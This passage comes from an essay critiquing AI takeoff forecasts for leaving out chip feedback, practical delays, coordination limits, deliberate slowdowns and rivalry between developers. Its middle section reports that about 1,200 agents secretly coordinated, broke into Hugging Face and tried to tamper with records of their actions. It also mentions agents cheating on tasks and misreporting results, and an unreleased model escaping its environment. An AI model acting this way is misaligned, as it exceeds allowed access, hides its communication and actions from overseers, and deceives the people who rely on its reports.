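The AI Futures Model takes the growth of compute as an input, so it leaves out any effect of AI on chip design or factory construction. This omission hardly affects fast takeoffs but makes slow ones look too likely.

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and AI's help with chips doubles that pace after a two-year delay. A takeoff that needs one order of magnitude still takes a year. One that needs five orders of magnitude takes 3.5 years instead of 5, and one that needs ten takes 6 years instead of 10.

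Halstead thinks including this feedback would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely", so he capped the length of most of his simulated takeoffs. The caps are a crude substitute because they remove long takeoffs but don't show whether the chips would arrive sooner, or by how much.

GATE lets AI do physical work without anyone having to build robots, which makes output grow too fast. But Greenblatt objected in his review for Epoch AI that it also leaves out faster factory-building by very capable AI. Adding the need to build robots and faster factory-building to GATE could therefore slow its economic growth and speed up its AI progress.

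The Full Takeoff Model includes hardware research, but not all the practical delays. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time. Chip manufacturing faces all of these obstacles, so the two-year delay in the example may be too short.

### Delays nobody has listed, and workers nobody can trust

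Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time it takes to retrain a model. Its forecasters concluded from this that they were probably missing other slow steps, and Halstead's six-month minimum for a quarter of his takeoffs is meant to cover them. He also reduced the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because its forecast seemed too certain. No data could determine how large such adjustments should be, but making none would assume that the model already includes every obstacle.

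The models only partly account for the difficulty of coordination. According to Chan and colleagues, a leading developer's chips could soon run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands of people. Modellers account for duplicated work with the exponent λ, but no organisation has ever grown from thousands of researchers to millions. If λ is 0.6, a workforce a thousand times as large makes progress 63 times as fast. If λ falls to 0.4 because millions of agents get in one another's way, the same workforce makes progress only 16 times as fast.

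The agents may also misbehave. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to complete security tests while isolated from one another. Instead they set up a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. More ordinary failures include cheating on tasks and misreporting results.

Halstead suggests that trustworthiness and judgement could become the limit on how much coding a company hands over to AI. He acknowledges the reply that shortcomings in these areas already reduce coding uplift, so a forecast that extrapolates uplift includes their effect. But this reply works only if trustworthiness improves as fast as technical skill. If it improves more slowly, it will limit uplift more and more.

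The time people spend checking AI's work could tightly limit how much it speeds up research. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, AI can't make engineers more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo forecasts a 20-fold uplift when the Automated Coder arrives, which leaves at most 5% of the original time for checking and everything else people still do. A company could stop checking, and its research would then go faster until a failure halted the work.

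That has already happened to some extent. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment.

### Choosing to go slower

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have explicitly assumed that developers go as fast as the technology allows. Its earlier documentation implied that the dates allowed for political delays, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. In a post calling for a deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues likewise assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" for their November forecast.

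A forecast that assumes nobody slows down can differ greatly from an overall prediction. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 40% chance that somebody will. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%.

By November 2026, a slowdown was no longer hypothetical. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both had models far more powerful than those on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release.

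A company that holds back a release can still use the model in its own research, so the software feedback continues. But the company loses sales that would have paid for more chips, and outsiders see less of what its AI can do. Forecasts based on revenue or public benchmarks would then lag behind the research. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point about risk, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

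Pausing training affects the feedback directly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by six weeks, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). Six weeks is short compared with the uncertainty in any takeoff forecast. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would go through less than half a doubling in that period.

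Laws could have a much larger effect. Anthropic's chief executive argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His November sequel proposes principles for legislation, including, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

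Anyone who sets such a limit needs a measure of capability, and modellers have struggled to find one. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist conceded that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and don't fully reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

The August version of the AI Futures Model can estimate how restrictions on compute would affect progress, but not whether anyone will impose them. Local opposition is already restricting compute a little. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. The three-year total is about a ninth of the largest cloud companies' estimated capital spending for 2026 alone.

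A model can reasonably leave out policy when a government is using it to decide whether to act, because a forecast that already assumed action could make acting seem unnecessary. But it is a mistake to quote the resulting date as a prediction.

### More than one developer

The AI Futures Model follows a single leading company, while the Full Takeoff Model and GATE treat the whole world's AI research as one project. In reality, several developers split the chips and researchers and repeat much of one another's work, so progress is slower than in a pooled project. They also copy one another's advances and hesitate to stop while rivals continue. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants common safety standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

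If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, the pause delays the date a milestone is first reached by no more than that company's lead. If the company is three months ahead, even a year-long pause delays the milestone by at most three months. Theft would shorten the lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself.

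Rivalry between states could also slow takeoff. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might take or threaten preemptive action if it expected AI to give a rival a decisive military advantage. An attack on data centres or chip factories would reduce the supply of compute.
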